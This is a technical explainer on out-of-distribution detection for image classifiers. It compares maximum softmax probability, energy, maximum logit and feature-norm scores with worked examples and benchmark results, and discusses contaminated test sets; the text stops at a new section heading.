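# Softmax, energy and feature-norm scores for out-of-distribution detection, and how regularisation changes them

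## How a classifier's outputs are used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, at test time, inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. An ordinary image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to any picture, so a model trained only on skin lesions will label a photograph of healthy skin as a type of lesion. An OOD detector separates such inputs from in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. The detectors that require the least extra computation take a number the classifier already produces, such as its highest class probability, and compare it with a cut-off.

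*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave an early example of a classifier whose probabilities were unreliable as measures of confidence but still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. When given random noise, it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the test digits it got wrong. But the noise still tended to score lower than the test digits as a whole, with a randomly chosen digit receiving a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

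### The parts of a classifier

A classifier for C classes has two parts. The encoder, which contains nearly all the layers, maps an input x to a feature vector z, which holds the p activations of the last hidden layer. A final linear layer then computes the C logits, or raw class scores, as Wz + b, where W has one row of p weights for each class and b has one offset for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

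The softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows quickly, so modest gaps between logits become large gaps between probabilities. For example, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 96.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute classifiers' confident predictions on noise to this effect.

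Training adjusts the encoder, W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Labels are usually one-hot, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the loss for one image is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss reaches zero only at p_y = 1, which no finite logits can produce. So even when the network already classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its logits.

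Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how z changes in this late phase, across seven datasets and three families of network. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, which are as wide as C directions allow (about 96 degrees for ten classes). The rows of W line up with the class means, and the prediction reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues observed this pattern, called neural collapse, on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a ResNet-18 whose features do not collapse in the same way on test images, and the definition of neural collapse does not specify where the features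 of an OOD input will fall.

A regulariser is any change to the loss, labels, data or parametrisation during training that constrains what the network learns. This is wider than the textbook sense of a penalty added to the loss. The kinds that matter for OOD scores are these:

- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes.
- Mixup blends two training images, CutMix pastes part of one into the other, and both mix the labels in proportion.
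- Modern training recipes combine several such changes with longer schedules and averaged weights.
- Normalisation during training fixes the length of the logit or feature vector, which closes off the route of lowering the loss by scaling up.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Compactness losses pull the features of each class together.
- Outlier training adds images from outside the classes, often with a target that spreads the probability evenly.

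### From a score to a decision

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a function S that gives each input a number, with high values indicating in-distribution (ID) inputs. The decision rule in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least some threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. A post-hoc score works on a trained classifier without retraining it. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the softmax output, the maximum logit and energy scores use the logits, and the feature-norm and distance scores use the feature vector z.

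Where the threshold should go depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and that varies from one application to the next. Researchers therefore tend to report two standard figures. Suppose a score gives these values to ten ID and ten OOD inputs:

- ID: 9.6, 9.1, 8.7, 8.3, 7.9, 7.4, 6.8, 6.1, 5.2, 3.5
- OOD: 7.1, 6.4, 5.6, 4.9, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.7, 2.0, 1.3

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Here, the six highest ID scores each exceed all ten OOD scores, which gives 60 pairs, and the other four exceed nine, eight, seven and four. The ID score is therefore higher in 88 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for chance.

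FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. Accepting nine of the ten ID inputs would give only 90%, so the threshold must drop to 3.5 to accept all ten. Six OOD inputs score above 3.5, so FPR95 is 60%. With a 90% target, the threshold would be 5.2 and the detector would accept only three OOD inputs, so the lowest-scoring ID input doubles the error. On a test set of thousands, no single image has that much influence, but the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images still determine the threshold.

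FPR95 is defined in two ways, depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second release of a standard benchmark, treat OOD as positive. They set the threshold to flag 95% of the OOD inputs, and the error is the share of ID inputs that are also flagged. In the toy set, this means flagging every input that scores 7.1 or lower, including four ID inputs, so the error is 40%, compared with 60% under the first definition. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, and some papers that don't state which they use. The choice doesn't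 affect AUROC, because swapping the classes reverses both the labels and the ordering.

### Only the order of the scores counts

AUROC compares pairs, so it depends only on the rank order of the scores. The same goes for FPR95, because the threshold moves with the ID scores. Here is what happens to the toy set under three changes:

| Change to the scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 60% |
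| Halve every score | 88% | 60% |
| Halve only the OOD scores | 99% | 10% |
| Halve only the ID scores | 41% | 90% |

A regulariser that shrinks every score by the same factor does not change detection. It affects detection only if it changes the scores of ID and OOD inputs differently. Knowing that a training method "reduces feature norms" or "lowers confidence" is therefore not enough to tell whether it improves or worsens detection.

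In deployment, someone has to fix the threshold in advance. If all the toy scores halved and the threshold stayed at 3.5, the detector would reject four of the ten ID inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make the related criticism that AUROC measures how much the ID and OOD scores overlap but not how wide the gap between them is. Two detectors can both reach 100% AUROC even if one has a wide range of workable thresholds and the other has almost none.

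Rescaling the logits can change how the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks inputs, unlike rescaling the score itself. For example, an input with logits (4, 0, 0) has an MSP of 96.5%, and one with logits (4, 2, −6) has an MSP of 88.1%. Dividing every logit by 10 changes these to 42.7% and 45.7%, which reverses their order. The same division would not change a ranking by maximum logit, but MSP depends on all the logits. In practice the effect seems to be modest. Zhang and colleagues compared plain MSP with a version that divides the logits by one fitted constant, called the temperature. For a network trained on ImageNet, the temperature raised AUROC from 76.0% to 77.1% on the harder test sets and from 85.2% to 87.6% on the easier ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, AUROC on the harder test sets changed by less than a tenth of a point.

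### Near and far test sets

All these figures depend on which OOD inputs the researcher picks. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates the difference with a network trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include mammals, trees and vehicles. For this network, the photographs of house numbers in the SVHN dataset are far-OOD, and the cats, trucks and ships of CIFAR-10 are near-OOD. At the time, the best methods reached about 99% AUROC on SVHN and about 85% on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% with a large pre-trained network. They also tried the task by hand and got 96%, which gives a rough idea of how hard it is to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

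*OpenOOD* (2022), the first release of the benchmark, separates near-OOD from far-OOD test sets by two kinds of shift. A semantic shift introduces new classes, and a covariate shift changes how the images look, for instance from photographs to drawings, with or without new classes. Near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. The groups in Zhang and colleagues' later release are now the usual test pairs, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them.

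| Training set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are so varied that out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets can't be divided into near and far by meaning alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the test sets by how well detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet by construction. On CIFAR-100, where the test sets are grouped by meaning, near-OOD is not always harder. MSP, for example, scored 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

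The choice of test set can also change which detector performs better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran two detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images. The first detector wrongly accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of SVHN images, while the second accepted 14.1% and 5.0%, respectively.

### Contaminated test sets

Many of the supposedly OOD images used to test ImageNet classifiers contain ImageNet objects, a problem that went largely unexamined for some years. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found ID objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%) had far fewer. In some cases the OOD class is itself an ImageNet class or part of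 one, as with "hayfield" and "hay". In the rest, an ImageNet object happens to appear in the image, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

A detector is right to accept an image that contains an ID object, but the benchmark counts this as a false positive if the image is in the OOD set. If these contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images would also accept 95% of the contaminated images in Species, giving an FPR95 of about 54%. Real contamination is often a small object in the background, so a perfect detector's actual FPR95 is probably lower. Still, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" on Species contained ID objects.

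Errors in the test sets also penalise better detectors more. In one test image, a pole stands beside an empty desert road. A strong vision transformer recognised the pole, an ImageNet class, and gave it a high probability, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, which counted as a correct rejection. On Species, cleaning the test set cut the error rate by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, the better detector. Early ImageNet results therefore understated how well detectors worked and how much they differed.

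Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye. NINCO is hard because some of its classes look like ImageNet classes. Their best detector accepted 84% of the doughnuts, mostly as bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions. The older sets are still in use, however. SSB-hard supplies half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet, and on the same assumption as before, a perfect detector would reach only about 79% AUROC on it. Its contamination may be part of the reason it was placed in the "hard" group.

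Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that test sets gathered from outside ImageNet, even with clean labels, let a detector respond to the style of the photographs. When they zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the predicted class stayed the same, but the image fell by almost 40% in the rankings of two newer detectors. They then assembled 31,807 images from ImageNet's own larger collection and checked them by hand. Across nine detectors and 13 architectures, the newer methods barely improved on MSP at spotting new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, had found that several feature-based scores clearly beat MSP on NINCO when used with a pre-trained transformer. More than half of NINCO's classes come from a wildlife photography site, so style may explain some of that lead. But the two studies also used different networks, and they do not separate the effect of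 the networks from that of style.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built the most recent test set, in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from ImageNet's own validation images. They checked images that an earlier relabelling effort could not assign to any class, and confirmed that 655 show something outside the thousand classes. With one strong network and the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each test set, FPR95 was 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. Almost every earlier ImageNet evaluation had counted these images as ID. They make up 1.3% of the validation set, so a detector that correctly rejected them all would have used about a quarter of the 5% of ID rejections permitted at FPR95.

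## Maximum softmax probability and energy

With f_max for the largest logit, the formula for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

MSP(x) = exp(f_max) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline for detecting both a classifier's own mistakes and inputs from outside its classes. Their CIFAR-10 network separated its test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and their CIFAR-100 network did so with 91%. A sentiment classifier for film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The results were weaker when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. AUROC fell to 75% for newsgroup posts on five held-out subjects, and to 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs.

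Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(f_max) shows what the score measures:

MSP(x) = 1 / Σ exp(f_c − f_max)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. Because of the exponential, classes with logits far below the largest contribute very little, so the MSP mostly reflects the gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones.

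### Confidence far from the training data

An unfamiliar input can also have a high maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for ReLU networks, a very common type, MSP approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

The proof relies on the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as this pattern stays the same, the network computes one linear function plus an offset. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function and offset. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit has the form α·s_c + a_c, with a fixed slope s_c and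 offset a_c, so the lead of the logit with the largest slope over every other logit grows without limit. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no offsets, the MSP is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear weights in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. Dividing the logits by a temperature T doesn't help, because the input only has to go T times as far to reach the same confidence. A radial basis function network, whose units respond to the distance from training points, instead gives almost uniform probabilities far from the data. Later work looked for fixes that keep the ReLU. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence to using a single estimate of the weights, and takes the uncertainty in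 them into account. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of squared features, so that it eventually outgrows the other logits.

The theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. It does show that nothing in the architecture limits high confidence to inputs that resemble the training data.

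### The energy score

An energy-based model gives every possible configuration a number, its energy, and makes low-energy configurations more probable. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, apply this idea to an ordinary classifier by defining the energy of pairing an input with class c as −f_c. The resulting class probabilities are those of the softmax, and the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is the energy score:

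S_E(x) = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Liu and colleagues define energy with a leading minus sign, as physicists do for free energy, and then threshold the negative energy. Here, the energy score is signed so that high values indicate ID inputs.

This "log-sum-exp" is a smoothed version of the maximum. It always lies between f_max, which it approaches when one logit dominates, and f_max + log C, which it reaches when all C logits are equal. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives the exact link between the two scores:

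log MSP = f_max − S_E

Liu and colleagues illustrate what the subtraction removes with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The identity implies that the largest logits were about 11.19 and 7.10. The largest logit and the energy score therefore differed between the images by almost the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removed nearly all of the difference. They argue that this happens in general, because f_max and S_E both tend to be higher for ID inputs.

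Four made-up logit vectors show how the scores can part ways:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| (4, −2, −4) | 0.997 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (10, 9.8, 0) | 0.550 | 10 | 10.60 |

The second vector is the first with 4 subtracted from every logit, so its MSP is the same, while its energy score is half as large. The third is the first divided by 2, which shrinks the differences between logits, so MSP falls as well. The fourth, which could come from a photograph of a dog that might be either of two similar breeds, ranks last by MSP and first by energy.

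Energy can also fail on far-away inputs. On the path that Hein and colleagues describe, the energy score eventually changes at a rate proportional to the largest slope. If that slope is positive, the score rises without limit and the input looks more and more familiar. Energy detects inputs that MSP misses only if every slope is negative, because the energy score then falls without limit while MSP still climbs to 100%.

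### The maximum logit

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, f_max, as a score because of cases like the dog in the last row. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and a classifier spreads its probability among them. A low MSP can therefore mean that the image is unfamiliar, or that it is familiar but its exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit doesn't drop when another class has a similar logit.

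For a network trained on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. For an ImageNet network tested on Textures, it raised AUROC from 80% to 87%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%, so experiments on small datasets had shown little of this benefit. The maximum logit also works for networks that label several objects in one image. These networks give each class its own yes-or-no probability instead of using a softmax, and applying one to their logits cut AUROC by 19.6% on the MS-COCO dataset.

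Rearranging the identity gives the maximum logit as the sum of the energy score and log MSP, f_max = S_E + log MSP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the other logits rise, the energy score rises, MSP falls and the maximum logit stays the same. Which score works best therefore depends on whether the other logits tend to be higher for ID or OOD inputs. Shijo and colleagues found that this varies with the network and the rank of the logit.

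### Temperature and the logit gap

For the vector (8, 2, 0), raising the temperature T takes MSP from 0.997 at T = 1 to 0.936 at T = 2 and 0.500 at T = 10. A short calculation shows how temperature also changes the order of inputs. For large T, exp(f/T) is close to 1 + f/T, and the softmax formula becomes

MSP ≈ (1/C) · (1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T)

where f_mean is the average of all the logits. At high temperature, MSP therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average logit, instead of above its nearest rivals. This explains the earlier reversal of (4, 0, 0) and (4, 2, −6): the second vector has a closer runner-up, but its top logit is 4 above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the first.

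Liang and colleagues used this effect in their 2017 detector, ODIN, together with a small change to the pixels that raises the classifier's confidence. They found that when two images have the same average gap between the top logit and the rest, the ID image tends to have more spread-out logits. For example, a dog looks like a cat and nothing like a truck, so an image of a dog has a high "cat" logit and a low "truck" logit. At ordinary temperatures, the high "cat" logit lowers the image's MSP even though the image is ID. A high temperature removes most of this penalty. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the benefit of raising T levelled off beyond about 100.

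Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score, LogitGap, that measures the gap directly:

LogitGap(x) = average of (f_max − f_c) over all classes c other than the top one

LogitGap equals f_max − f_mean multiplied by C/(C − 1), so it ranks inputs as MSP does in the limit of high temperature. The paper includes a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of MSP with a temperature above 2(C − 1). With a thousand classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, where MSP and LogitGap rank inputs almost identically. The theorem therefore doesn't cover MSP at its usual temperature of 1. Liang, Hou and colleagues recommend keeping only the N highest logits, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs and mostly add noise. They use at most 100 ID images and some synthetic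 outliers to choose N.

LogitGap keeps the size of the gaps between logits, which the softmax compresses, but like MSP it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. For example, the logit vectors (8, 2, 0) and (4, −2, −4) both have a LogitGap of 7.

Temperature affects energy differently. With temperature T, the energy score is T · log Σ exp(f_c/T), which approaches T · log C + f_mean for large T. The first term is the same for every input, so at high T the ranking depends only on the average logit. Liang, Hou and colleagues observed that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits, which they illustrate with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If this holds more widely, a high temperature removes the part of the energy score that separates the two groups. That would explain why Liu and colleagues found that detection got worse as they raised T from 1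 to 1,000, and why they recommend leaving it at 1.

### Whether energy measures density

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer energy: it is supposed to be aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a low score means a rare input. The argument goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They read the logits as defining a joint density over images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the total equal one. Summing over the labels gives

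log p(x) = S_E(x) − log Z

The normalising constant Z can't be computed in practice, but it is the same for every input. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that leaving it out does not change how inputs are ranked.

The algebra is correct, but it defines a density for any function that outputs C numbers, trained or untrained. This density resembles that of the training images only if training makes it so, and ordinary training does not aim to. The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, and *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding any value c(x), which can differ for each input, to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The energy score, however, changes by c(x). Choosing c(x) = −S_E(x) would give every image an energy score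 of zero without changing the predictions or the loss. Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom by adding a second training objective that raises the likelihood of the training images, so that the shift shared by all the logits would carry information about density.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the energy score of the training data because it raises the correct logit. But training also lowers the other logits, so the net effect is not obvious. For a small gradient step applied directly to the logits, the change in S_E is proportional to p_y − Σ p_c², where y is the correct class. This is never negative when the correct class already has the highest probability. Training therefore tends to raise the energy score of images the network classifies correctly, by less and less as p_y nears 1. This increase is a by-product of reducing the loss, and it doesn't establish how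 the energy score changes for images outside the training set.

In a standard network, the shift common to all the logits depends largely on the initial weights and weight decay rather than the data. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss for the C rows of the final weight matrix W sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows, and weight decay steadily shrinks it. If the sum gets close to zero, the average logit is nearly the same for every input. Energy then varies because the logits spread further from their average for some inputs than for others. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) writes a logit, without its offset, as the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight row times the cosine of the angle between the two. A longer feature vector in the same direction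 therefore multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

There is also some direct evidence against the density reading. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their joint model, JEM, on CIFAR-10 and used both its log density and its MSP for detection. Liu and colleagues later set these figures beside the energy score of an ordinary classifier:

| AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
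| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEM, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The energy that JEM had learned as a density did worse than the same network's MSP on all three test sets. The energy of a classifier that had never learned a density did much better on two of them. This comparison is imperfect because JEM's training only approximates the likelihood and the networks differ. But even generative models that compute an exact density can do far worse. Glow, for example, scored 5% on SVHN, which means that it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it had learned from. Since an accurate density would not guarantee good detection, interpreting energy as a density poorly explains why energy works when it does.

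### Energy against MSP on benchmarks

The original results favoured energy. Liu and colleagues used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD test sets, and energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. (These networks had no extra training. Fine-tuning them to open an energy margin between ID images and outliers lowered the error much further.)

AUROC improved less, rising from 90.9% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10. It fell from 91.9% to 91.0% on SVHN and from 88.5% to 85.2% on Textures, even though FPR95 improved on both. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another WideResNet, where energy reduced FPR95 from 41.5% to 28.7% but left AUROC at about 92%. On their ResNet-18 and VGG11 networks, however, AUROC rose by two to three points.

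This is probably because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images. Under MSP, many of these are ambiguous, like the dog of uncertain breed, and energy ranks them higher. The threshold can then be stricter, even if the rest of the ranking hardly improves or gets slightly worse.

On ImageNet, how the scores compare depends heavily on the network. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) compared them on ten pre-trained networks, using the two near-OOD and three far-OOD test sets that are now standard. The table gives the average AUROC.

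| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.2% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 78.1% | 72.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 72.2% | 64.2% |
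| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 73.8% | 57.6% |
| Average of the ten | 81.0% | 78.9% | 73.9% |

Energy beats MSP on the first three networks but does worse on the other seven, by more than 20 points on ConvNeXt-B. MSP stays between 79% and 84% on all ten. Testing only on a ResNet-50 would have suggested that energy is the better score. Energy compares more favourably on FPR95, as it does on CIFAR-10, but MSP still has the lower average FPR95, 65.5% against 72.1%.

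Architecture may partly explain why energy wins on three networks, since they are the only ones of the ten whose feature vectors have no negative entries. It can't be the whole explanation, because Shijo and colleagues found that energy did worse than MSP on a ResNet-50d, a close relative of the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 86.1% against 77.8%. On a MobileNetV3, energy did better, at 64.3% against 75.0% for MSP. On a Swin transformer, the maximum logit did best at 47.9%, followed by energy at 48.7% and MSP at 54.2%. Pre-trained networks also differ in how they were trained, and many of the newer ones were trained with label smoothing and image mixing. Comparisons of downloaded networks can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

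*TriScore* (2026) identifies another weakness of raw energy. Training can leave some classes with systematically larger logits than others, so an input can score high merely because it resembles one of those classes. To correct for this, TriScore subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

### How much the top logit contributes to energy

In the table above, the maximum logit has a higher AUROC than energy on all ten networks. The identity suggests why. Written as

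S_E = f_max + (−log MSP)

it splits the energy score into the maximum logit and a remainder, which is large when the classifier is unsure. Whenever MSP is any good as a detector, the remainder tends to be larger for OOD inputs. It therefore adds to their energy scores and makes them look more familiar.

Kim and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, the top logit makes up on average 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images. On ConvNeXt-B the shares are 94.3% and 87.9%. The maximum logit and energy perform almost identically on ResNet-50, but they are 16 points of AUROC apart on ConvNeXt-B. The gap can be this large because detection depends on differences between inputs, and even a small remainder can be as large as those differences. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have an energy score of 10 and the average shares for ConvNeXt-B. Their top logits are then 9.43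 and 8.79, so the maximum logit ranks the pair correctly even though their energy scores are equal.

The remainder can get large when there are many classes, since its upper limit is log C, or 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand classes. If all thousand logits are 0, every class has the same probability and the energy score is 6.91. If one logit is 6 and the other 999 are −1, the score is only 6.65, although the top class has a probability of 52%.

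The top logit's share also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a final layer without bias terms, the share never falls as the feature vector is scaled up, and that it approaches 100%. They studied this because SCALE, an existing detector, multiplies the feature vector by an input-dependent factor before computing the energy. With their corrected version of that factor, the top logit's share on ResNet-50 rises to 100.0% for ID images and 99.9% for OOD images, so the energy is nearly equal to the maximum logit.

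Scaling the logits down has the opposite effect. For logits (8, 2, 0), the top logit makes up 99.96% of the energy score, but only 54% after all three are divided by 10. As the logits shrink further, the energy score approaches log C plus the average logit. A training method that shrinks the logits can therefore change how energy ranks inputs, even if it divides every logit by the same number.

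## The feature norm

The feature norm is the length of the feature vector z. Two versions are common:

L1 norm: ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_p|

L2 norm: ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + … + z_p²)

The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the activations' absolute values. For z = (3, 4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L1 norm is 7. Either norm can serve as an OOD score, with larger values indicating ID inputs and smaller values indicating OOD inputs. Neither score uses the logits or the predicted class.

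Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, gave early evidence that unfamiliar inputs have shorter features. They trained a small network on MNIST digits with two units in its last hidden layer, so that they could plot each image as a point on a plane. Characters from the Devanagari script often landed closer to the origin than digits did, but the two groups overlapped considerably, and most of the characters got a high softmax probability for some digit. Dhamija and colleagues therefore used training on outliers to increase the difference in length.

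If the final layer has no biases, a zero feature vector makes every logit zero, so every class gets the same probability. A long feature vector also gives every class the same probability if it is at right angles to every row of the layer's weight matrix W, so a large feature norm does not guarantee a confident prediction.

### Length and angle in the logits

Each logit depends on the length of z and on its direction:

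f_c = ‖w_c‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_c + b_c

Here w_c is the row of W for class c, and θ_c is the angle between w_c and z. Suppose the biases are zero, the rows have length 1, z has an L2 norm of 10, and the cosines for three classes are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The logits are then (8, 2, 0). Halving z doesn't change the angles, but it changes the logits to (4, 1, 0). The energy score falls from 8.00 to 4.07, while MSP falls only from 0.997 to 0.936.

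Energy does not always fall as features get shorter. With zero biases, it approaches log C as z shrinks to zero, and with many classes this can exceed the energy of a fairly confident prediction. With non-zero biases, the logits approach b and the predicted probabilities approach softmax(b).

The same numbers show why training might lengthen the features of familiar images. Halving z raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.003 to 0.066 if the first class is correct, but cuts it from 6.00 to 3.07 if the second class is correct. A network can therefore lower its loss by giving long features to images it classifies correctly and short ones to images it is likely to get wrong. The loss does not include OOD images, so it gives no direct reason for their features to be short. They may still be short if OOD images resemble the hard training images more than the easy ones.

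Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two factors separately. Their MaxCosine score is the largest cosine between z and any class's row, and their MaxNorm score is the length of z. They leave out the biases and treat the rows of W as equally long, which neural collapse predicts for a well-trained network. The maximum logit is then MaxCosine times MaxNorm, up to a constant. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with three losses and averaged AUROC over six OOD test sets:

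| Training loss | MaxNorm | MaxCosine | Maximum logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 56.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Focal loss (less weight on easy images) | 43.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Cross-entropy with centre loss (pulls each class together) | 64.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

The maximum logit's ability to detect OOD inputs here comes almost entirely from the angle. With focal loss, OOD features were longer than ID features more often than not. This fits the account of training above, because focal loss removes much of the benefit of lengthening the features of images the network already classifies correctly.

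The norm did help a little when Zhang and Xiang replaced the product with a weighted sum of the two scores. They chose the weight using Gaussian noise, and AUROC for the cross-entropy network rose to 82.3%. MaxNorm also depends heavily on training. With the same architecture, it reached 76.4% using a cosine classifier, which computes its logits from the angles alone, and 89.9% when they added centre loss.

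### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

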